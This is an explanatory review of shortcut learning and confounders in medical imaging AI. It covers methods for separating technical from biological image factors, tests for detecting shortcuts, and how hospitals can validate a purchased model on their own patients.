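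In addition to the mutual information penalty, MIMM-X adjusts the weight of each task during training, partly according to that task's current loss, and learns how much weight to give each confounder. Without these additions, its accuracy on the brain scans was 46% to 54% on all three test sets, no better than guessing. A developer would have to tune several interacting components, and would need images with reliable confounder labels to tell whether the tuning had worked.

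Rebalancing becomes harder as confounders are added. The disease and two yes-or-no confounders make eight combinations, and each further confounder doubles that number, so some combinations may contain very few patients. In the brain experiment, resampling enlarged the training set by 224% by copying existing images. A penalty that works without copying images could become more useful with more confounders, but the experiments used at most three.

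The third experiment was closer to ordinary hospital data because only the patient's sex was deliberately correlated with effusion, while age and the presence of other lung diseases kept their natural distributions. Accuracy on the reversed set was 57.4% for the baseline, 69.4% with rebalancing and 70.2% with MIMM-X. However, treating other lung diseases as a confounder is questionable, because if one of them causes fluid to collect around the lung, its signs may be a legitimate reason to suspect effusion.

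### Using two versions of the same CT scan

Researchers can isolate some confounders without separate disease labels or a correlated training set, because a hospital can produce two versions of the same image. A CT scanner's software can reconstruct one set of measurements with different filters, called kernels. A soft kernel gives a smooth image, and a hard kernel gives a sharper but noisier one. The patient and their position are identical in both versions, so any difference between the images is technical.

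Pan, Seeböck and colleagues (2025), in *Disentanglement of Biological and Technical Factors via Latent Space Rotation*, used such pairs to separate the kernel's effects from the tissue's. They trained an autoencoder on small patches of lung, then froze its encoder and used it to represent each patch as 512 numbers. They subtracted the numbers for one patch from those for another, both for pairs showing the same place with different kernels and for pairs showing different places with the same kernel.

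A linear classifier learned to tell the two kinds of difference apart, and its weights gave the main technical direction in the latent space. The researchers added further directions from the remaining differences, plus the average difference between the two kernels. If P is a matrix whose columns are these directions, at right angles to one another and each of length 1, the split is:

technical part = P Pᵀ z

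biological part = z − P Pᵀ z

The team then sorted the patches into 5 to 50 tissue types, using either the biological part or the whole representation. Using only the biological part increased the agreement between the two kernels' maps of the same lung by 19% on average, measured by the adjusted Rand index. The method also did better than four alternatives, including a β-VAE and ComBat.

The evidence that the split is clean is weaker. A linear classifier predicted the kernel with 91.6% accuracy from the technical part but only 61.4% from the whole representation. Pan and colleagues take this to show that the technical part holds the scanner's effects. But the technical part is a linear function of the whole representation, so any linear classifier that works on the technical part has an equivalent that works on the whole. The lower accuracy must come from how the researchers trained or restricted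 the classifier. Predicting the kernel from the biological part would be a more useful test for leakage, but they don't report that result.

Unlike the benchmark, this study includes patients from outside the training data. Pan and colleagues applied the method without retraining to 102 people with a scarring lung disease, whose scans were made with scanners from four manufacturers and 23 kernels. They used the mix of tissue types in each person's lungs to predict survival, and reported results for five different numbers of tissue types. The hazard ratio, which measures how strongly a predictor is associated with the risk of death, was higher with the biological part in four of the five cases. With 40 tissue types it was lower, at 1.52 compared with 2.17. The paper gives no confidence intervals for these ratios, and a higher ratio doesn't necessarily mean more accurate predictions.

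### When datasets encode the same thing differently

Separating the confounder may not help at a new hospital if the network represents the disease differently there. *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure in Brain MRI* (Luu and Tuchinov, 2026) tested this with 4,167 scans from 17 public datasets. It compared eight ways of turning a scan into a list of numbers, from simple brightness statistics to large pretrained models, without retraining the models.

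The task was to recognise which of four MRI sequences (patterns of radio pulses) had produced a scan, so guessing would be 25% accurate. A linear classifier trained and tested on scans from the same dataset was 84% to 97% accurate on average. When it was trained on 16 datasets and tested on the remaining one, accuracy fell to between 44% and 55% for six of the eight representations. Accuracy was higher for 3DINO (72%) and SAM-Med3D (69%), which had been pretrained on scans of many parts of the body.

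All eight representations also revealed which dataset a scan came from, with 84% to 95% accuracy compared with 6% for guessing. But this didn't explain the failures, because 3DINO was best both at identifying the dataset and at recognising sequences in a new dataset.

The better explanation was that the sequences differ along a different direction in each dataset. Suppose T1 and T2 scans (two of the sequences) differ by (1, 0) in dataset A and by (0, 1) in dataset B. A linear classifier trained on A uses only the first number, which is the same for both kinds of scan in B, so it does no better than chance there. Subtracting each dataset's average doesn't help, because shifting all of B's points equally leaves the difference between its T1 and T2 scans at (0, 1).

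To measure this, Luu and Tuchinov calculated the distance and direction of each sequence's average from the centre of its dataset. They then calculated the cosine of the angle between that direction and the average direction for the same sequence in the training datasets. A cosine of 1 means the directions agree completely, and in the example it is 0. Recognition tended to transfer better to datasets with higher average cosines, with a rank correlation of 0.60. Agreement wasn't sufficient, since the brain model BrainIAC had fairly consistent directions but transferred poorly. The differences between its sequences were small compared with the variation within each one.

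They then tried four ways of removing the dataset signal:

- INLP, which Rahbar also used, repeatedly removes the linear directions that identify the dataset.
- LEACE removes all linear information about the dataset while changing the features as little as possible.
- CORAL gives every dataset's features the same averages, spreads and correlations.
- Adversarial training learns a transformation that makes a dataset classifier fail.

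With eight representations, this gave 32 combinations, none of which significantly improved recognition in a new dataset. Seven made it significantly worse. The removal itself often worked. For the seven representations from networks, LEACE cut the accuracy of identifying the dataset to between 3% and 26%. But it also lowered the accuracy of recognising the sequence within the training datasets by 14 to 24 points, whereas removing 15 random directions lowered it by only 1 to 5 points.

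Luu and Tuchinov conclude that the directions that distinguish the datasets also contain information about the sequence. Some of the loss may have a simpler cause. Seven of the 17 datasets contained only one sequence, and a method that removes everything associated with a dataset of T1 scans will probably remove some of what marks them as T1. The same conflict makes a dependence penalty difficult to use without rebalancing.

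The results also change the interpretation of Rahbar's earlier experiment on brain scans, in which removing site information brought no significant gain. Rahbar thought the features had too little clinical information to begin with. In the new study, the features contained plenty of information about the sequence, but removal still failed.

This doesn't refute supervised splitting, because Luu and Tuchinov corrected the features of frozen models, while a split changes what the encoder learns. A sequence is also an easy, image-wide property rather than a disease. When they tried to predict the patient's sex, a subtler property, correction helped in one case, raising accuracy with the simple brightness statistics from 51% to 61% when they subtracted each dataset's average and to 65% when they used CORAL. CORAL had no significant effect on sex prediction with any of the seven network representations.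 But the study does reveal a problem that the 2026 benchmark couldn't detect, because the benchmark's training and test images came from the same collections, where the signs of disease are likely to be encoded in the same way.

### Removing demographic information

One large study with external tests found a benefit from removing demographic information, although it measured fairness rather than diagnostic accuracy. In *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023; published in *Nature Medicine* in 2024 as *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*), Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from MIMIC and tested them on five other datasets. They compared ordinary training with methods that resample patient groups, give more weight to groups with poor results, or use adversarial training to remove information about age, race or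 sex.

The fairness gap is the difference between two groups in how often a network misses disease. In detecting an enlarged heart, ordinary networks had a gap of about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. On held-out MIMIC images, some of the corrected networks closed this gap while keeping a similar AUC.

The improvement didn't reliably carry over to other hospitals. Networks with a higher AUC on MIMIC also tended to have a higher AUC elsewhere, but in 5 of the 16 combinations of task and patient characteristic, networks with smaller fairness gaps on MIMIC tended to have larger gaps on the external data.

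Yang and colleagues first excluded networks with a poor AUC on MIMIC. Among the rest, choosing the network whose features contained the least information about a demographic characteristic gave smaller external gaps, on average, than choosing the one with the smallest gap on MIMIC. Adversarial training gave the smallest average external gap of the methods they compared. The averages covered 42 combinations of dataset, task and characteristic.

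The direction of this result is plausible, but the reported p-values, one below 10⁻¹¹⁶, shouldn't be taken literally. A rank test on two sets of 42 results can't produce a value that small. The researchers probably treated averages from 1,000 random resamples as separate observations.

Removing a characteristic also has drawbacks. Among networks trained to recognise X-rays with no abnormality, those with smaller fairness gaps tended to have larger differences between groups in how well predicted risks matched real ones. Some characteristics are also causes of disease, as sex is for breast cancer. For these, Yang and colleagues recommend matching the network's reliance on the characteristic to its causal effect instead of removing it.

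## Checking a model before clinical use

Developers choose whether to use supervised splitting during training, but a hospital that buys a finished model needs to know whether the model relies on a shortcut and whether it works on the hospital's own patients. Several tests address these questions without a disentangled representation. Some involve training many extra networks, so only the developer can realistically run them. The most useful test for a hospital needs only recent scans, reliable diagnoses and the model's scores.

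### Changing how strongly a model encodes an attribute

In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model's diagnosis depends on an attribute such as age. They trained many versions of the model that differed in how strongly they encoded the attribute. If the versions that encode it more strongly also produce more unequal results across patients, the attribute is probably contributing to the errors.

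In the main experiment, the networks had to detect pleural effusion in the NIH chest X-rays, and the attribute was age. Each network had two prediction layers on top of the same features, one for effusion and one for age. The team multiplied the age layer's training signal by a chosen number before it reached the features. A positive number encouraged the features to encode age, a negative one discouraged it, and zero gave an ordinary effusion classifier. The team trained five networks at each of 25 settings, for a total of 125.

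The team measured how well a linear predictor could recover age from each network's frozen features. Predicting the average age for everyone gave an error of 13.6 years, compared with 11.9 for an ordinary effusion network and 6.4 for a network trained only to predict age. The team also measured how each network's errors varied with age by fitting a logistic curve of its predictions against age, once for patients with effusion and once for those without, and averaging the sizes of the two slopes. A slope of 0.02 means the odds of a positive prediction change by a factor of e^0.2, or 1.22, with every ten years of age.

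If age is a shortcut, networks that encode it less should have larger age errors and flatter slopes, so the two should be negatively correlated. Brown and colleagues repeated the experiment after strengthening or removing the link between age and effusion in the training data.

| Training data | Age difference between patients with and without effusion | Correlation | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
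| Original | 3.1 years | −0.22 | 0.882 |
| Biased | 11.2 years | −0.67 | 0.901 |
| Balanced | Close to zero | 0.12 (not significant) | 0.883 |

The test worked as it should. The experiment is also good evidence that a probe score can't measure how much a network relies on an attribute. Among networks with an age error of 8.5 to 9.5 years, from which age was about equally readable, the odds changed by 1.6% per decade of age after balanced training and by 47% after biased training.

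A negative result is harder to interpret. In a model for skin diseases, patients with acne were 18.6 years younger on average than the others, and the model missed acne much more often in older patients. The correlation was −0.18, with a p-value of 0.07, and Brown and colleagues conclude that a shortcut was not the main cause. But −0.18 is close to the −0.22 that they treated as evidence of a shortcut for effusion, so they can claim only that they did not detect one for acne. They also note that the test doesn't measure how much harm a shortcut does, and that it becomes unreliable if the settings don't produce a wide range of encoding.

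Brown and colleagues tested age and race, not hospital or scanner. A developer could replace the layer that predicts age with one that predicts the scanner, then track the difference in sensitivity between scanners. Age can be a real risk factor, so they count its influence as a shortcut only if it affects fairness without considerably improving performance. That allowance isn't needed for scanners, so the results would be easier to interpret.

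### Estimating external performance from internal data

A developer with no outside images can try to estimate the external AUC from the training hospital's data alone. Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, do this by training a second network on images whose pixels they have randomly rearranged. Rearranging destroys the anatomy and leaves only the histogram, which records how many pixels have each brightness. If the second network still predicts the disease, the team attributes its success to differences in how the hospital acquired the images. The estimate is:

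estimated external AUC = internal AUC − shuffled AUC + 0.5

The team tried this on X-rays, CT scans, heart tracings (ECGs), lung sounds and discharge summaries. The table gives some of the results.

| Training data | External data | Internal AUC | Shuffled AUC | Estimate | Actual external AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC chest X-rays | CheXpert | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| CheXpert | MIMIC | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
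| MIMIC and NIH | CheXpert | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Public COVID-19 X-rays | Toronto hospitals | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Diagnostic chest CT | Radiotherapy CT | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| German ECGs | Russian ECGs | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.70 |

The estimate was closer than the internal AUC to the real external AUC in 8 of 11 comparisons. Its average error was about 0.05, compared with 0.17 for the internal AUC. But guessing 0.70 for every dataset would have given an average error of only about 0.06. Nobody could have chosen 0.70 without seeing the results, but its similar error shows that 11 comparisons are too few to prove much about the formula.

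Subtracting one AUC from another also lacks a strong justification. In the earlier two-cue example, a network that used both the disease sign and the scanner had an internal AUC of 0.98. If shuffling destroys the disease sign but leaves the scanner cue intact, the scanner alone gives an AUC of 0.95, so the estimate is 0.98 − 0.95 + 0.5 = 0.53. But the true AUC at a hospital where scanner and disease are unrelated was 0.65.

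The histogram is an imperfect stand-in for shortcuts. It can reflect real disease, since a large effusion makes part of the image whiter. Ong Ly and colleagues checked this by testing the shuffled networks on shuffled external data. The average AUC was only 0.52, so little of what the networks had learned transferred. But a real sign of disease, such as whiteness caused by fluid, might also fail to transfer if the second hospital's software sets brightness differently. The histogram also omits any cue that depends only on position. For example, the vertical flip that Won and colleagues added to breast scans was a powerful shortcut, but flipping an image doesn't change its histogram.

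The test is still worth running because it takes little effort and doesn't require naming a cue first. A high shuffled AUC is a reason to find out what differs between the images of sick and healthy patients. The estimate shouldn't replace an external test.

### How early the answer appears

Networks process an image in layers, and simple patterns tend to emerge in the early ones. Boland, Goatman and colleagues (2024) use this to locate shortcuts in *There Are No Shortcuts to Anywhere Worth Going*. They train a simple classifier on the output of each layer and measure prediction depth, the earliest layer at which the classifier and all later ones agree with the network's final answer. For example, if the network's final answer is "diseased", and the first of five classifiers answers "healthy" but the other four answer "diseased", the prediction depth is 2. A network that relies on an easy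 shortcut should have a lower prediction depth than one that has to recognise disease.

Boland and colleagues report that the method could isolate the layers where a shortcut appeared, across several shortcuts, datasets and kinds of network. A shortcut's visual complexity correlated with the depth at which it appeared and with how much the network relied on it. *Beyond Distribution Shift*, which discussed when easily learned features do harm, likewise recommends monitoring both a network's accuracy and how it learns early in training.

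In a related experiment, *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) compares two networks trained on CheXpert, one with the original images and one with artificial cues added that matched the diagnosis perfectly. When the cue was faint noise, classifiers attached to the earliest layers were already extremely confident. With small local cues, the overconfidence appeared only in later layers. Checking which layers are overconfident could therefore help detect the diffuse cues that saliency maps handle badly, but it might not distinguish a local cue such as a side marker from a sign of disease.

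The researchers planted the cues themselves, so they had a network trained without them for comparison. A developer with ordinary hospital data doesn't know which images are free of shortcuts. An early answer may also come from an obvious sign of disease rather than a shortcut.

### Comparing where networks look

OSCAR turns saliency maps into a statistical test. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) compares the network under audit with two others. One predicts the suspected attribute, such as sex. The other, a reference network, is trained to diagnose the disease on data balanced for that attribute. The method divides each saliency map into regions, ranks the regions by importance, and takes each region's median rank across all test images.

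The question is then whether the audited network ranks the regions like the attribute network for reasons that the reference network doesn't explain. Let a be the correlation between the audited and attribute rankings, b the one between audited and reference, and c the one between attribute and reference. The partial correlation is:

(a − bc) / √((1 − b²)(1 − c²))

If a is 0.8, b is 0.5 and c is 0.4, the result is 0.76, so most of the resemblance remains after allowing for the reference network.

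In one experiment on CheXpert, researchers made sex match the presence of effusion in 99.5% of training images. The partial correlation was about 0.9 for one type of network and between 0.76 and 0.80 for another, and it fell towards zero as they added training images that broke this pattern. A probe was less informative. For the first type of network, it predicted sex with an AUC of 0.924 after biased training and 0.909 after balanced training. For the second, the AUCs were 0.877 and 0.758, so the probe detected some of the difference between biased and balanced training.

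A single median map can hide a cue that occurs in only some images. In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026), Achara, Manickam and colleagues instead made a separate map for each image and sorted the maps into eight recurring patterns. They estimated each pattern's error rate on half of the test images, then used these rates to pick the riskiest 20% of the other half. Those images contained substantially more than 20% of the errors, so an auditor with limited time could start with them.

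The method worked best when the attribute appeared in a specific part of the image. On chest X-rays, where the attribute was sex, the shortcut maps often highlighted the breast shadow or areas outside the lungs. Giving these regions less weight inside a vision transformer, and giving regions linked to the disease more weight, reduced the accuracy gap between the best and worst patient groups from 37 percentage points to 24. The same change barely helped a second type of network.

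For the lymph-node slides, the attribute was the hospital, and the maps were mostly diffuse. The gaps of 40 and 32 points shrank by only 3 to 4 points. Even the reference network had a gap of 28 points in one case, so balancing the hospitals had not produced a clean standard for comparison. This experiment is the most relevant to cross-hospital failure, and it suggests that location-based methods are poorly suited to stain or scanner cues.

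These tests make very different demands on the tester.

| Test | What the tester needs | Must someone name the cue? |
|---|---|---|
| Varying the encoding (Brown and colleagues) | Training data with attribute labels, and over 100 training runs in the published version | Yes |
| Shuffled pixels (Ong Ly and colleagues) | Training data and one extra training run | No |
| Prediction depth (Boland and colleagues) | The network's internal layers and, to interpret the result, a network without the shortcut | No |
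| OSCAR (Achara and colleagues) | The trained network, two extra networks and attribute labels | Yes |

*ShortKit-ML* collects several traditions of shortcut detection, including probes and measures of fairness, into one toolkit for the features of medical imaging models.

### Testing on the hospital's own cases

A hospital can avoid most of these difficulties by testing the model on its own recent patients. The model scores each new scan, and staff treat patients as usual without seeing the score. Radiologists then establish the diagnoses without knowing the scores, and the hospital compares the scores with the diagnoses. The scans should be consecutive, because someone who picks good examples may leave out the faint or awkward cases on which the model fails.

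The number of diseased patients limits how precisely such a test can measure a model's sensitivity. If the model finds 45 of 50 diseased patients, the exact 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity is 78% to 97%, so the hospital can't tell whether it misses one patient in five or one in thirty. If it finds 180 of 200, which is the same proportion, the interval narrows to 85% to 94%. When 5% of scans show the disease, the hospital needs about 1,000 consecutive scans to get 50 cases and 4,000 to get 200.

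Sensitivity is much harder to estimate within subgroups. If 80% of patients with a collapsed lung already have a chest drain, as in the data that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues studied, a sample of 50 cases would include only about 10 without one. If a model finds 9 of those 10, its true sensitivity for untreated cases could be between about 55% and nearly 100%. The hospital may have to search its archive for more untreated cases and report their results separately from the consecutive series.

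The hospital should also check the threshold above which the model raises an alarm. The review *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* cites a chest X-ray system whose specificity at one fixed threshold ranged from 0.566 to 1.000 across five datasets. That is between 0 and 434 false alarms per 1,000 healthy patients, depending on the dataset. A hospital that adjusts the threshold needs to test the new one on fresh cases.

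Local testing matters even for software that performs a simple task. Saiviroonporn, Tongdee and Wongveerasin found in *Deep learning for tubes and lines detection in critical illness* that a model trained elsewhere on general patients' X-rays generalised poorly to their hospital's intensive care unit. They recommend evaluating outside models locally, including commercial ones. Their result also suggests that such software may mislabel chest drains when used to prepare a shortcut test.

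A new version of a model needs its own test, even if its internal AUC hasn't changed. *AI without representation is just inequity at scale* describes research, partly on medical images, in which the same training process produced models that did equally well on held-out data but behaved differently under stress tests.

A hospital's scanners and patients will change after it starts using a model. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (Dombrowski, Prenner and Kainz, 2024) distinguishes this drift, which can be gradual or sudden, from a single unusual scan. An unusual scan makes one result less trustworthy, but drift is a reason to retest the model and perhaps retrain or withdraw it. The paper also reviews methods that estimate accuracy before the true diagnoses are available. These estimates can prompt an early check, but the hospital needs the true diagnoses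 to confirm that performance has fallen.

### Regulatory guidance and published evidence

The US Food and Drug Administration, Health Canada and the UK's medicines regulator have jointly published non-binding guiding principles for machine learning in medical devices. The fourth, as summarised by Ong Ly and colleagues, is that developers should keep training and test sets separate and consider the site where the data were acquired.

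Published studies often don't include even one external test. Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, reviewed 705 studies that adapted foundation models to medical images. They could confirm independent external validation in only 173 (24.5%), and only 10 (1.4%) reported on calibration or uncertainty. These were research studies, so the figures don't show how thoroughly companies test the products they sell.

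Disentangled representations are still a research tool in this area. The studies that tested them on medical images used existing datasets, and none describes a regulator or hospital using them to decide whether to approve a model.

### A worked order of tests

Suppose a company offers a hospital a model that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. The company trained the model on 10,000 X-rays from each of two other hospitals. Collapsed lungs were present in 8% of the images from the first and 2% from the second, and the company reports a pooled internal AUC of 0.88. All the figures here are invented, except the intervals and the hospital-only AUC, which are calculated from the others. The tests that take the least effort come first.

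1. **Look for confounders in the records.** By the formula used for Zech and colleagues' data, a program that knows only the hospital has an AUC of 0.66. The buyer therefore asks for the AUC within each training hospital, and the company reports 0.86 and 0.85. These are fairer starting figures than 0.88. They don't establish whether the model uses the hospital as a cue.

2. **Search for cues that nobody has named.** The company runs the shuffled-pixel test and asks a radiologist to review edited images or the traversals of a variational autoencoder. The radiologist notices differences in brightness and patient position. This justifies labelling those cues and testing them, but not rejecting the model. If the radiologist had noticed nothing, that would justify very little, because these methods can miss small markers and faint noise.

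3. **Test each suspected cue on the model.** Chest drains go on the list whatever the search found. The model detects 92% of collapsed lungs with a drain and 70% of those without. Untreated collapses may be smaller, so the company compares cases of similar size, and most of the gap remains. This justifies retraining on data in which drains are equally common with and without a collapsed lung. The company then repeats the first three tests on the new model.

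4. **Test the model at a hospital that supplied no training data.** The new model's AUC is 0.84, close to its internal results. This justifies a trial at the buyer's hospital. It doesn't rule out a shortcut that the hospitals share, as DeGrave and colleagues warn. If the AUC had dropped to 0.70, the company would have had to compare patients, labels and image processing before blaming a shortcut.

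5. **Run the model silently at the buyer's hospital.** Before starting, the hospital decides that the lower end of the confidence interval for sensitivity must be at least 80%, both overall and for patients without drains. It also sets a limit on false alarms, which the model meets. Over 4,000 scans, the model finds 180 of 200 collapsed lungs, with an interval of 85% to 94%, so it passes overall. But it finds only 48 of the 60 without drains, with an interval of 68% to 89%. The hospital has no grounds for relying on the model in the emergency department, where most patients arrive untreated. It can collect more untreated cases or ask the company to improve the model.

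6. **Repeat the local test when something changes.** If a later version passes and goes into use, the hospital tracks its scores and alarm rate by machine and department. A new scanner, a software update or a jump in alarms justifies another silent test on the affected scans, and the hospital suspends the model there until it has the results.
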